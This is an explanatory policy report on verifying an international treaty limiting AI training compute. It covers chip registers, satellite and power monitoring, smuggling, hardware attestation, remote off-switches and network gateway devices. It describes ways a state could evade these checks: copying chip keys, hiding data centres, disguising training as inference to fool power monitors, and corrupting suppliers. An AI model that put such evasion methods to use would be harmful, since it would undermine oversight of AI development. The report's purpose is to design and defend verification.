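| Factory counts and custody records | New chips that go missing | Where they went, and chips sold before counting began | Yes, after the chips arrive |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their declared area | Chips whose keys someone has copied | Yes, by switching chips off |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Sites that nobody suspects | Yes, by refusing entry |
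| Satellites | Most sites with at least 10,000 chips | Small or disguised sites | Only by disguising the site |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Loads that resemble ordinary industry | Yes, by falsifying records |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sites of any size | Projects with a few loyal staff | Partly, through threats |
| National intelligence | Purchases, messages and plans | Anything the agencies fail to penetrate | Only through secrecy |

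Counting chips at the factory is useful only if inspectors can follow them afterwards. MIRI's draft treaty covers any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Members would have 120 days to move these chips into declared sites and register their serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would stay on the register until the treaty's technical staff certified their destruction, because a chip written off as broken could otherwise be repaired and moved to a secret site.

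Small errors in such a register matter because there are so many chips. One that accounted for 99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would still miss about 200,000. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the number of chips with no known owner, perhaps a million today, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cheater would still have to gather those chips in one place or link many small sites.

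Location checks could help show when a registered chip has been moved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a chip that sends signed answers to servers around the world, which time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if an answer arrives within a hundredth of a second of the server's request, the chip that signed it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make a chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and installs it in a device near the server, because that device can then answer while the real chip is on another continent.

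Satellites work best on large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and must shed the same amount of heat, yet it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have large cooling towers, so the towers make it easy to identify. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size.

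Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts would be unusual for an office block but not for a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 chips, looks the same as that of millions of ordinary businesses.

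These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with deliberate concealment, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips is possible, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A site of that size would reach a limit of 10^25 operations in one to 12 days.

People may notice a secret data centre that satellites miss. Suppose 200 people know about it, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If only 20 people know, it is 10%. The true figures could be much lower in a state that selects its staff for loyalty and threatens their families, so MIRI's draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives. Scher and colleagues are more hesitant about paying whistleblowers, which a government might see as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

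Interviews work best when there are few people worth questioning. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could ask these people what they are working on and check that they still hold the jobs they claim. If 40 of E's best engineers had left their companies and nobody would say where they had gone, the other members would have reason to investigate further. But E could coach its engineers before the interviews. The draft also lets a researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, and that oversight might discourage honest answers.

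### Smuggling and rented computing power

The best current evidence on how smugglers get chips past controls comes from American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These are one country's rules rather than a treaty, but smugglers would probably use the same routes to get around either. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

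In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In an earlier case, prosecutors alleged that chips had travelled through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a US senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $100 million buys about 3,200 chips. Together, these chips could perform 10^25 operations in about five weeks, but would need 10 years to perform 10^27.

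Senator Mike Rounds was promoting a bill to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The bill passed the Senate in May 2026 but still needed approval from the House of Representatives. Such rewards work better against smuggling by companies, which can pay large fines, than against a government that runs its own secret project.

Congress is also close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested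 and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has now said that it will require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install Nvidia's software, which can report the chips' location for US government audits.

Even perfect tracking of chips' locations would not reveal who is using them remotely. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet while every chip stays in its documented location. In the five-state example, E's engineers could train a forbidden model in D, whose government is honest but does not ask data centres who their customers are.

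A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such companies using chips it already has. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House has added further provisions on overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

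These rules depend on knowing who the customer is, which a chain of shell companies can hide. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Nvidia's major customers, the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. A treaty would have an advantage because its members could check what a data centre computes as well as who pays for it. If inspectors can establish that no training run in D exceeds the limit, E gains nothing by renting chips there under a false name.

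### A coalition or everyone

One way to close havens is to bring every country into the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly done this, with 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Negotiators would also have to satisfy many governments that own few AI chips and may see little reason to admit foreign inspectors.

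MIRI's draft starts with a smaller group of countries that can deny chips to everyone else. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its Executive Council. Members could keep and use AI chips under monitoring. Outsiders normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. Members would also use their own intelligence services to watch outsiders. If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence (AI more capable than people at every mental task), members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

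The draft has the United States and China lead because they have the most advanced AI industries and the most influence over other countries, not because they are trustworthy. The two distrust each other deeply, and the draft gives each its own verification effort as well as all the information that the common technical body collects. An agreement among friendly states that excluded China would put fewer secrets at risk, but it would leave out the largest potential violator.

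Controlling supply also has limits, because refusing to sell new chips does nothing about those that outsiders already own. It also requires the cooperation of the Netherlands, South Korea and especially Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Taiwan might be unable to sign a treaty because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement that includes the United States.

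Outsiders might respond by building their own chip industries. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably stay so for some years, but it would become easier if less advanced chips were enough for a dangerous model. The threat of force is also less convincing against some countries than others. Members might agree to bomb a data centre in a weak and isolated state, but probably not one belonging to a nuclear power or a close ally.

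A coalition that controls chips therefore looks like a better starting point than universal membership, since it can begin with the few countries that matter most. However, it still has to add members over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China alone, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up.

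### Whether to admit a distrusted state

The main benefit of admitting E is access. As a member, E would have to register its chips, admit inspectors and not hide data centres from satellites. Even a false declaration would be useful, because finding a single undeclared site would prove a violation. If E stayed outside, the others could find the same site but would have no agreement to enforce.

North Korea shows the value and the limits of this. It accepted IAEA safeguards in 1992 and declared a small amount of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples did not match its account. Based on the samples and intelligence from member states, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council in 1993, 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

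Treaty membership gave the world an early warning but did not make North Korea comply, and the country left the treaty in 2003. Later six-country talks also stalled over verification, and the December 2008 round ended without agreement on the details of a protocol, according to Kim's *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy*.

The risks of admitting E come mostly from what it would receive: copies of confidential files, knowledge of where the others are looking, and a vote on disputed cases. The others can avoid much of this by giving E the duties of a member without all the privileges. Inspectors would check E's data centres just as they check everyone else's, but E would not see their search plans or the files on other states. Under MIRI's draft, most members would have roughly this status, since only the United States and China have a right to everything the technical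 body collects. E would accept such terms only if it gained something in return, such as a supply of chips. If E were one of the two leading AI powers, it would probably insist on a full share of the information and the votes, and the others would have to protect their secrets by other means.

E might also join to obtain chips and then leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must give up or permanently disable its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. A state that has decided to break out might refuse. The draft is therefore stricter about selling chipmaking equipment, even to members, than about selling chips. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory could keep supplying new ones long after E had left.

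## Monitoring built into AI chips

Even a complete register of E's chips would show only where its computing power is, not what E does with it. Baker and colleagues say that monitoring built into a chip gives the fullest view of what the chip does, because the chip itself handles the code and data. With outside devices and interviews, inspectors have to infer what happened. But E keeps the chips in its own buildings, and companies in other countries designed and made them, so inspectors can trust a chip's report only as far as they trust E and those companies.

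### How a chip reports on its own work

The report takes the form of an attestation, which, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), can cover the hardware's identity, configuration and operating state. If state A wants one from a chip in E's data centre, the process has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret signing key into the chip and records the matching public key.
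2. When the chip starts up, a small permanent program checks the signature on the firmware, the software that controls the chip at the lowest level. It loads the firmware only if an approved signer has signed it. This is *secure boot*.
3. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
4. A sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint. E therefore cannot reuse an answer from last month.
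5. A checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed software.

The secret key and the permanent program are the root of trust because every later step assumes that nobody has corrupted them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia's H100 already has a key installed at the factory, secure boot and signed reports.

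Once the agreed system software is running, it can also record the chip's work. Baker and colleagues describe *workload certificates*, signed records stating, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. The software could also record how much computation each job used. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a participant who cheats, because engineers built them for debugging and the firmware can access them.

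*Confidential computing* goes further by letting a chip process encrypted data that even the machine's owner cannot read. E could supply a secret model, and A could supply a secret safety test. Both would examine the testing program in advance, and only the result would leave the chip. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and the group OpenMined.

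E could still hand over certificates for its permitted jobs and hide the rest. One safeguard is a counter in the chip that E cannot turn back. If the counter shows that the chip has issued 312 certificates and E delivers 309, A knows that three are missing. A can also add up the chip-hours on the certificates and ask E to explain any missing hours.

Mislabelled work is harder to catch. E tells the system software which part of the memory holds the model and which holds the data, so it could disguise a forbidden model as harmless output. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether data move between chips in the pattern typical of training, but they list reliably identifying disguised models as an open problem. E could also connect unaltered chips to altered ones that keep no records, so each chip in a cluster would have to check that the others are running the same software.

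### Who has to be honest

Several companies handle a chip before it reaches E, and almost any of them could make its reports worthless.

| Participant | What a dishonest one could do | How others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Hide a circuit that falsifies reports after a rare signal | By studying the whole design |
| Factory | Add a circuit that is not in the design | By taking sample chips apart |
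| Packager | Swap in an altered chip | By opening sample packages |
| Tester | Pass chips that should fail | By repeating the tests elsewhere |
| Key holder | Copy secret keys and sign reports for work that never happened | Hardly at all, since the chip is unchanged |
| Firmware signer | Approve firmware that reports a false fingerprint | By inspecting the code |
| Data-centre operator | Open the chip and extract its key | By finding marks of tampering |

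Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, compare some of these threats for the US standards agency NIST. They rate the threat at 10 when a designer, a manufacturer and an integrator (who combines parts of the design from different firms) insert a hidden circuit together. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These ratings only rank the threats by severity. The rating is lower without the designer because a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that ordinary tests almost never produce, while a manufacturer has to add parts that are easier to spot.

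Of the participants in the table, only the data-centre operator must work in the state under inspection. The others are usually companies, and they may be in countries that nobody in the regime distrusts. Built-in monitoring therefore shifts much of the trust from member states to the supply chain. With Simmons's test-ban sensors, each state could add its own signing module, so one honest state could prevent a forgery. An AI chip, by contrast, normally has one designer, one factory and one set of keys, and the collusion threshold for each is one.

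The least trusted supplier may matter more than the least trusted state. State E can tamper only with the chips it holds, but a corrupt supplier could falsify reports from every chip it has sold, in all five states at once, and the members would find nothing suspicious when they compared results.

A single corrupt engineer at a supplier would have trouble hiding a change to an existing chip's design. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that such a change normally leaves a paper trail, needs several approvals and becomes known to many people in the manufacturing company. A government could hide the change more easily by ordering the company to cooperate. Copying a list of keys takes far fewer people than changing a circuit.

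### Why rivals would reject each other's chips

This problem would be especially difficult for the United States and China. If an American company designs a chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, China has reasons to distrust the chip both when it is being inspected and when it is the inspector. In a Chinese data centre, a hidden circuit could leak China's secrets or shut the chip down. In an American data centre, the designer could have arranged for the chip to report permitted work whatever it is doing. The factory's location in Taiwan offers China little reassurance.

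The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for their AI chips. American inspectors who relied on Huawei's system would be using a Chinese company's keys to check whether China was keeping the agreement.

These suspicions have some basis. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Nvidia's planned location-reporting software is also unlikely to reassure Chinese buyers.

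Aarne and Petrie study a *guarantee processor*, a small security processor that sits in a protective enclosure with the AI chip and checks the chip's work. Of the three ways they see to make one that rivals could accept, the quickest is to review an existing commercial design, but its makers probably built it to withstand less determined attackers. Engineers from both sides could instead design a new one together and justify every choice, which would make it much harder to slip in a hidden weakness.

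If the two blocs cannot work together, each could build its own processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. One honest processor would be enough to expose a false report from the other. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, unless they thought the blocs were conspiring. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

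This restores much of the protection that Simmons got from multiple signatures, but it works best with two blocs. If all five states distrusted each other, each device would need five processors, and any state could stop every device by making its own processor disagree. Both sides also have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

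### Weaknesses of current chips

Ordinary mistakes can make a chip's security features unreliable, even without a corrupt supplier. Baker and colleagues describe the record of these features as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have had failures in secure boot. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

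Some products have become more secure. Publicly known methods of getting around an iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. But chip companies compete on speed and release dates, and security can make chips slower and delay their release. Baker and colleagues found that these companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Leading AI chips also lack a separate region used only for security, which would be simpler to protect.

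Existing chip protections also had a different purpose from treaty verification. Ansari explains that the H100's security features keep customers of the same cloud service from interfering with each other, but do not protect the chip from someone who can physically attack it. In a treaty, the main suspect is the owner of the data center, who has physical access to the chips.

Baker and colleagues judge that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust but might prove good enough. The features now look less likely to be good enough, because since 2025 researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial confidential-computing protections. A company can fix some flaws with new firmware, but it cannot change a circuit or a permanent start-up program in a chip it has already sold.

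### Checking how chips are made

A better design would still need a trustworthy factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could corrupt a chip at any stage from design to manufacture. It compares existing countermeasures and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest checks on chips where a successful attack would do the most damage.

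Aarne and Petrie propose watching the factory with cameras and with staff from each major bloc. Someone other than the manufacturer would also test every guarantee processor, and the processors would be assigned to laboratories at random so that a cheat could not steer altered ones to a friendly tester. Testing alone is not enough, because a test can miss a hidden circuit that waits for a rare signal.

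Taking a chip apart can reveal such a circuit. Technicians remove the layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. They must then confirm that the photographs match the approved layout and that the layout matches the approved design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample of the chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance falls to 10% with 100 altered devices and 1% with 10. This sampling rate may be adequate against forbidden training, which takes many chips, but smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take only one altered device. Sending devices to customers at random would help, because a cheat could not be sure of receiving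 the altered ones.

Confirming that a chip matches its design also doesn't reveal weaknesses the designer built in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore suggests publishing the guarantee processor's design, so that anyone can study it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is a programmable chip, whose more uniform structure should make physical changes easier to see.

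Neither method detects a copied key. An AI chip could make copying harder by generating its own key, as Sandia's radionuclide detector did, but a dishonest designer might make the supposedly random key predictable.

Chip companies guard their designs and factory methods closely, so they would resist inspections by rivals. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. Members would have to trust such a body, but they could choose it jointly, whereas today they have to trust whichever company makes the chip.

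### Locks, licences and off-switches

The same hardware can enforce a rule as well as verify compliance with it. A *compliance-locked* chip will not run a forbidden job. This would help against hidden data centres, because smuggled chips would be of little use.

One kind of lock is an *offline licence*, a signed permission that expires. In one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would then be only as fast as one with 100, and would need about three years instead of 12 days to perform 10^25 operations.

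*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger lock with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as passing data in the right direction. The block produces a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

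The blocks switch off without receiving a signal, so they would still do so if a thief kept the chip in a shielded room without an internet connection. They need only the authority's public key, so a thief has no secret key to extract. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness in a computer system, but defeating Petrie's design would require disabling most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. However, the blocks could all fail together. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could license every chip, and destroying all copies of the key could permanently disable the chips. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups of the key in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and including several types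 of block, some of which use no cryptography.

Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days, so that a broken communications link does not stop legitimate work. But in seven days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If E renewed its licences and then withdrew from the agreement, it might finish a forbidden run before they expired.

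### Who can stop a chip

If state A alone controlled the off-switch by issuing licences, it could threaten to shut down state E's banks, hospitals and laboratories during an unrelated dispute. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any such arrangement, and points out that the IAEA cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

One remedy is to require several states to approve each decision. The effect depends on whether they are approving a licence or a shutdown. The table shows how this works for the five states.

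| Rule | Can A alone stop E's chips? | Can E alone keep its chips running? |
|---|---|---|
| A licence needs all five states | Yes, by refusing | No |
| A licence needs any three states | No | No, it needs two partners |
| A licence needs only one state | No | Yes, by licensing itself |
| Chips run until all five order a shutdown | No | Yes, by refusing |

If licensing chips requires unanimous approval, every member has a veto over everyone's computing power, so E could also stop A's chips. If shutting them down requires unanimous approval, this abuse is prevented, but punishing E becomes impossible because E can veto action against itself. Requiring approval from three of five members avoids both problems, as long as E has fewer than two reliable allies. In an agreement between two states, no voting rule can avoid both.

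The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if the council could not verify compliance. The council's decisions would therefore need as much protection from a dishonest member as the chips do. Ansari rates this kind of joint control as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers still have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when a government does not respond.

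One milder option, which Aarne and Petrie distinguish from a power to restrict particular users, is a fixed set of rules that applies to every chip in the same way. This would make it harder to single out one country. Baker and colleagues describe another option, licences that give the inspecting party information but no veto. A small, known group of E's own chips would approve E's licence requests, and A would monitor all communication with them. A could then see that a secret data centre was asking for licences, but could not shut down E's hospitals.

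### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

A *tamper-proof* chip would withstand any attempt to alter it, while altering a *tamper-evident* chip leaves signs that an inspector can find. Based on what different attackers can do, Ansari argues that a treaty needs only the weaker standard, tamper evidence.

Companies that want to avoid the rules will mostly look for software flaws, which existing methods can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal groups can also make selective physical attacks. A government with a specialised laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, and no protection is likely to stop it completely. But it would have to work on chips one at a time, which Ansari considers economically implausible for thousands of them. The protection therefore has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and make cheating by governments detectable. The IAEA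 similarly aims to detect cheating, not to make it physically impossible.

This argument is persuasive for chips in declared data centres. If E had altered 10,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site, an inspection of 30 random chips would find at least one altered chip 96% of the time, provided the signs of tampering were visible. The argument is much weaker for chips in hidden data centres, which no inspector will see. An off-switch in a stolen chip has to resist attack without help from inspectors, so enforcement requires chips that are closer to tamper-proof than monitoring does.

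Tamper evidence also doesn't protect against a corrupt supplier, because a chip that left the factory with a hidden circuit shows no signs of later interference. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments, since one change during design or manufacturing can affect an entire production run.

### The years before new chips take over

Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure monitoring features, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Imposing such features is possible because a few companies dominate chipmaking, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little or no time to spare.

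*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expresses confidence in the general idea of a guarantee processor but warns that early models may have to compromise on security. A new hardware laboratory at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative planned to release its first design profile in late 2026, with prototypes to follow.

Replacing existing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $600 billion. Waiting for normal replacement would cost much less, since owners buy new chips every few years anyway, but the old chips could remain useful to a cheat.

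If a treaty were signed in the next few years, most of the chips that inspectors encountered would be older models. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, after which manufacturers could recall some and add security hardware. MIRI's stricter draft would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that devices outside the chip might cover older models, but leave open whether this would work in every case.

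## Monitoring AI data centres from outside the chip

A power meter or network traffic recorder can monitor a chip of any age because it doesn't depend on anything inside the chip. It also eases the problem of trust, because State A can build its own meter even though it cannot build the AI chips in E's data centre. The readings then never pass through hardware that E or a chip company controls. Such devices can be far simpler than an AI chip, so engineers from several states could examine one design together or each build their own.

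E then has to accept foreign equipment among its machines. It has good reason to hesitate, because American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. A therefore needs assurance that E hasn't caused a device outside the chip to give false readings, and E needs assurance that the device isn't being used to spy.

### What a chip's power draw reveals

Training repeatedly processes data and then updates the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Running a finished model, called inference, does not update them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether this difference shows up in the electricity supply. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other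 kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways. Software that had learned from three of the disguises recognised the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth mixed small updates with long stretches of inference. It caught that disguise 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

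Software of this kind needs examples of cheating to learn from. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used examples of declared work instead. The operator declares what the chip will run, the inspectors record that work, and the monitor raises an alarm at anything that looks different. On a test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, some only five seconds long, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

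That is a good result for one chip, but if the same rate held for 100,000 chips with a probe each, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also used a single small model and disguises that did not adapt to the monitor. A government's engineers would make sure theirs did.

The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one disguised run completely. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no warning. If E's staff make the recording unsupervised, they can therefore hide training from the monitor without tampering with the sensor. Kimpson recommends supervising the recording and later testing the monitor with work that closely resembles the training it is supposed to catch. If inspectors from A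 and C are present, E would have to deceive or recruit both.

### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter on a building's power supply instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Two readings a second are enough to follow this pattern.

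In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. However, nobody had tested the method on readings from a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

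The same three researchers found that a meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

The inspectors know only the total energy used. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the numbers' format and values. E could declare work that might plausibly use a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the rest for a hidden job.

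Both spare energy and spare time limit the hidden job. As a share of what the chip could do if it ran only declared work, it can be no larger than the smaller of

h × (r₁ − r₀) / c + b and (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, and c is the least energy a hidden one can use. The allowance b covers uncertainty about the overhead, and g is how many times faster the chip runs hidden work than declared work. Even if the inspectors know the number format of the declared work, the measurements give r₁ = 2.19, r₀ = 1.10, c = 0.51, b = 0.26 and g = 2. In the worst case, at h = 0.42, both limits are about 1.16, so inspectors using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster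 number format.

This bound is deliberately pessimistic, since a cheat may be unable to get every advantage at once. In a test, though, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity. They could lower the bound to 5.9%, but only by assuming, among other things, that inspectors rerun the declared work and know the chip's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say there is not yet a deployable way to establish the clock speed. Power meters therefore look more useful for detecting training than for checking whether a declared run stayed below a limit.

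Power readings can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical emissions and similar signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. E would have good reason to prefer a meter that takes two readings a second for the whole building to a probe that takes 10 million a second on one chip, because the slower meter should reveal far less. Sabotage is a smaller concern, because a clamp-on probe does not interrupt the current.

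### Where to put a network tap

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data on a cable. Unlike a power meter, it requires no estimation, but it captures only the traffic on that cable. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the cables between racks of chips misses traffic between chips in the same rack.

The cables connecting a data centre to the outside world carry much less data than those between its chips, so inspectors could record everything on them. This traffic includes users' questions, the model's answers and files going in and out. Inspectors could observe training more directly by tapping the connections between chips, but they would probably have to sample that traffic at random because there is so much of it.

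An ordinary tap would be very useful for spying, since it would give A copies of E's models and of E's customers' messages. Equipment that alters traffic on its way through could also be used for sabotage, because the data centre would lose its connection if the equipment stopped. A passive tap, which only copies traffic, is safer in this respect.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device, placed where all traffic enters and leaves the building. It would keep E's data secret from A while making it hard for E to get the results of undeclared work out. The device works in five steps.

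1. A and E jointly produce a supply of random numbers.
2. The device cleans each packet, or small parcel of data. A packet's header has fields that the sender can fill in freely, which could hide a message, so the device overwrites them with the random numbers or with zeros.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message either.
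4. It computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the content of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to A, and E stores the content.
5. Later, A picks some hashes at random. E must supply the matching content to a secure facility, which checks the hashes and reruns the computation without showing A the data.

The random numbers come from a *coin-flip protocol*. Suppose A's device picks 0110 and E's picks 1011. Each device first sends the other a sealed commitment to its number, and then both reveal their numbers. The result has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ, which gives 1101. If either device chose at random, the result is random, however the other chose. Without the commitments, whichever device went second could choose its number to produce any result.

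The two sides watch each other's equipment through optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre.

| Part | Who relies on it | How it might cheat | How the other side would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | A | Send E's data to A along with the hashes | E gets a copy of everything it sends and recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer for outgoing hashes | E | Change or drop hashes before A gets them | A gets a copy of what leaves the re-timer |
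| Traffic cleaner | Both | Leave a hidden message in a header | Both sides see the cleaned traffic and know which random numbers belong there |
| Random-number devices | Each side has its own | Pick a number that carries a message | The other side's number scrambles it |

E's re-timer is there because A's hash processor could send correct hashes but vary the gaps between them to pass on a secret.

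This design doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. A and E can each assume that the other's electronics are corrupt. Both have to trust the splitters, but a splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres. A later draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), argues that inspectors can check such a splitter with a microscope, whereas there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no hidden weakness.

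Simmons's test-ban sensors also let each party trust only its own part, but a sensor could hide a message in the random number used to make its signature. A hash uses no random number, so the same data always produce the same hash, and E can recompute it and detect any difference. This removes much of the conflict between preventing forgery and preventing leaks.

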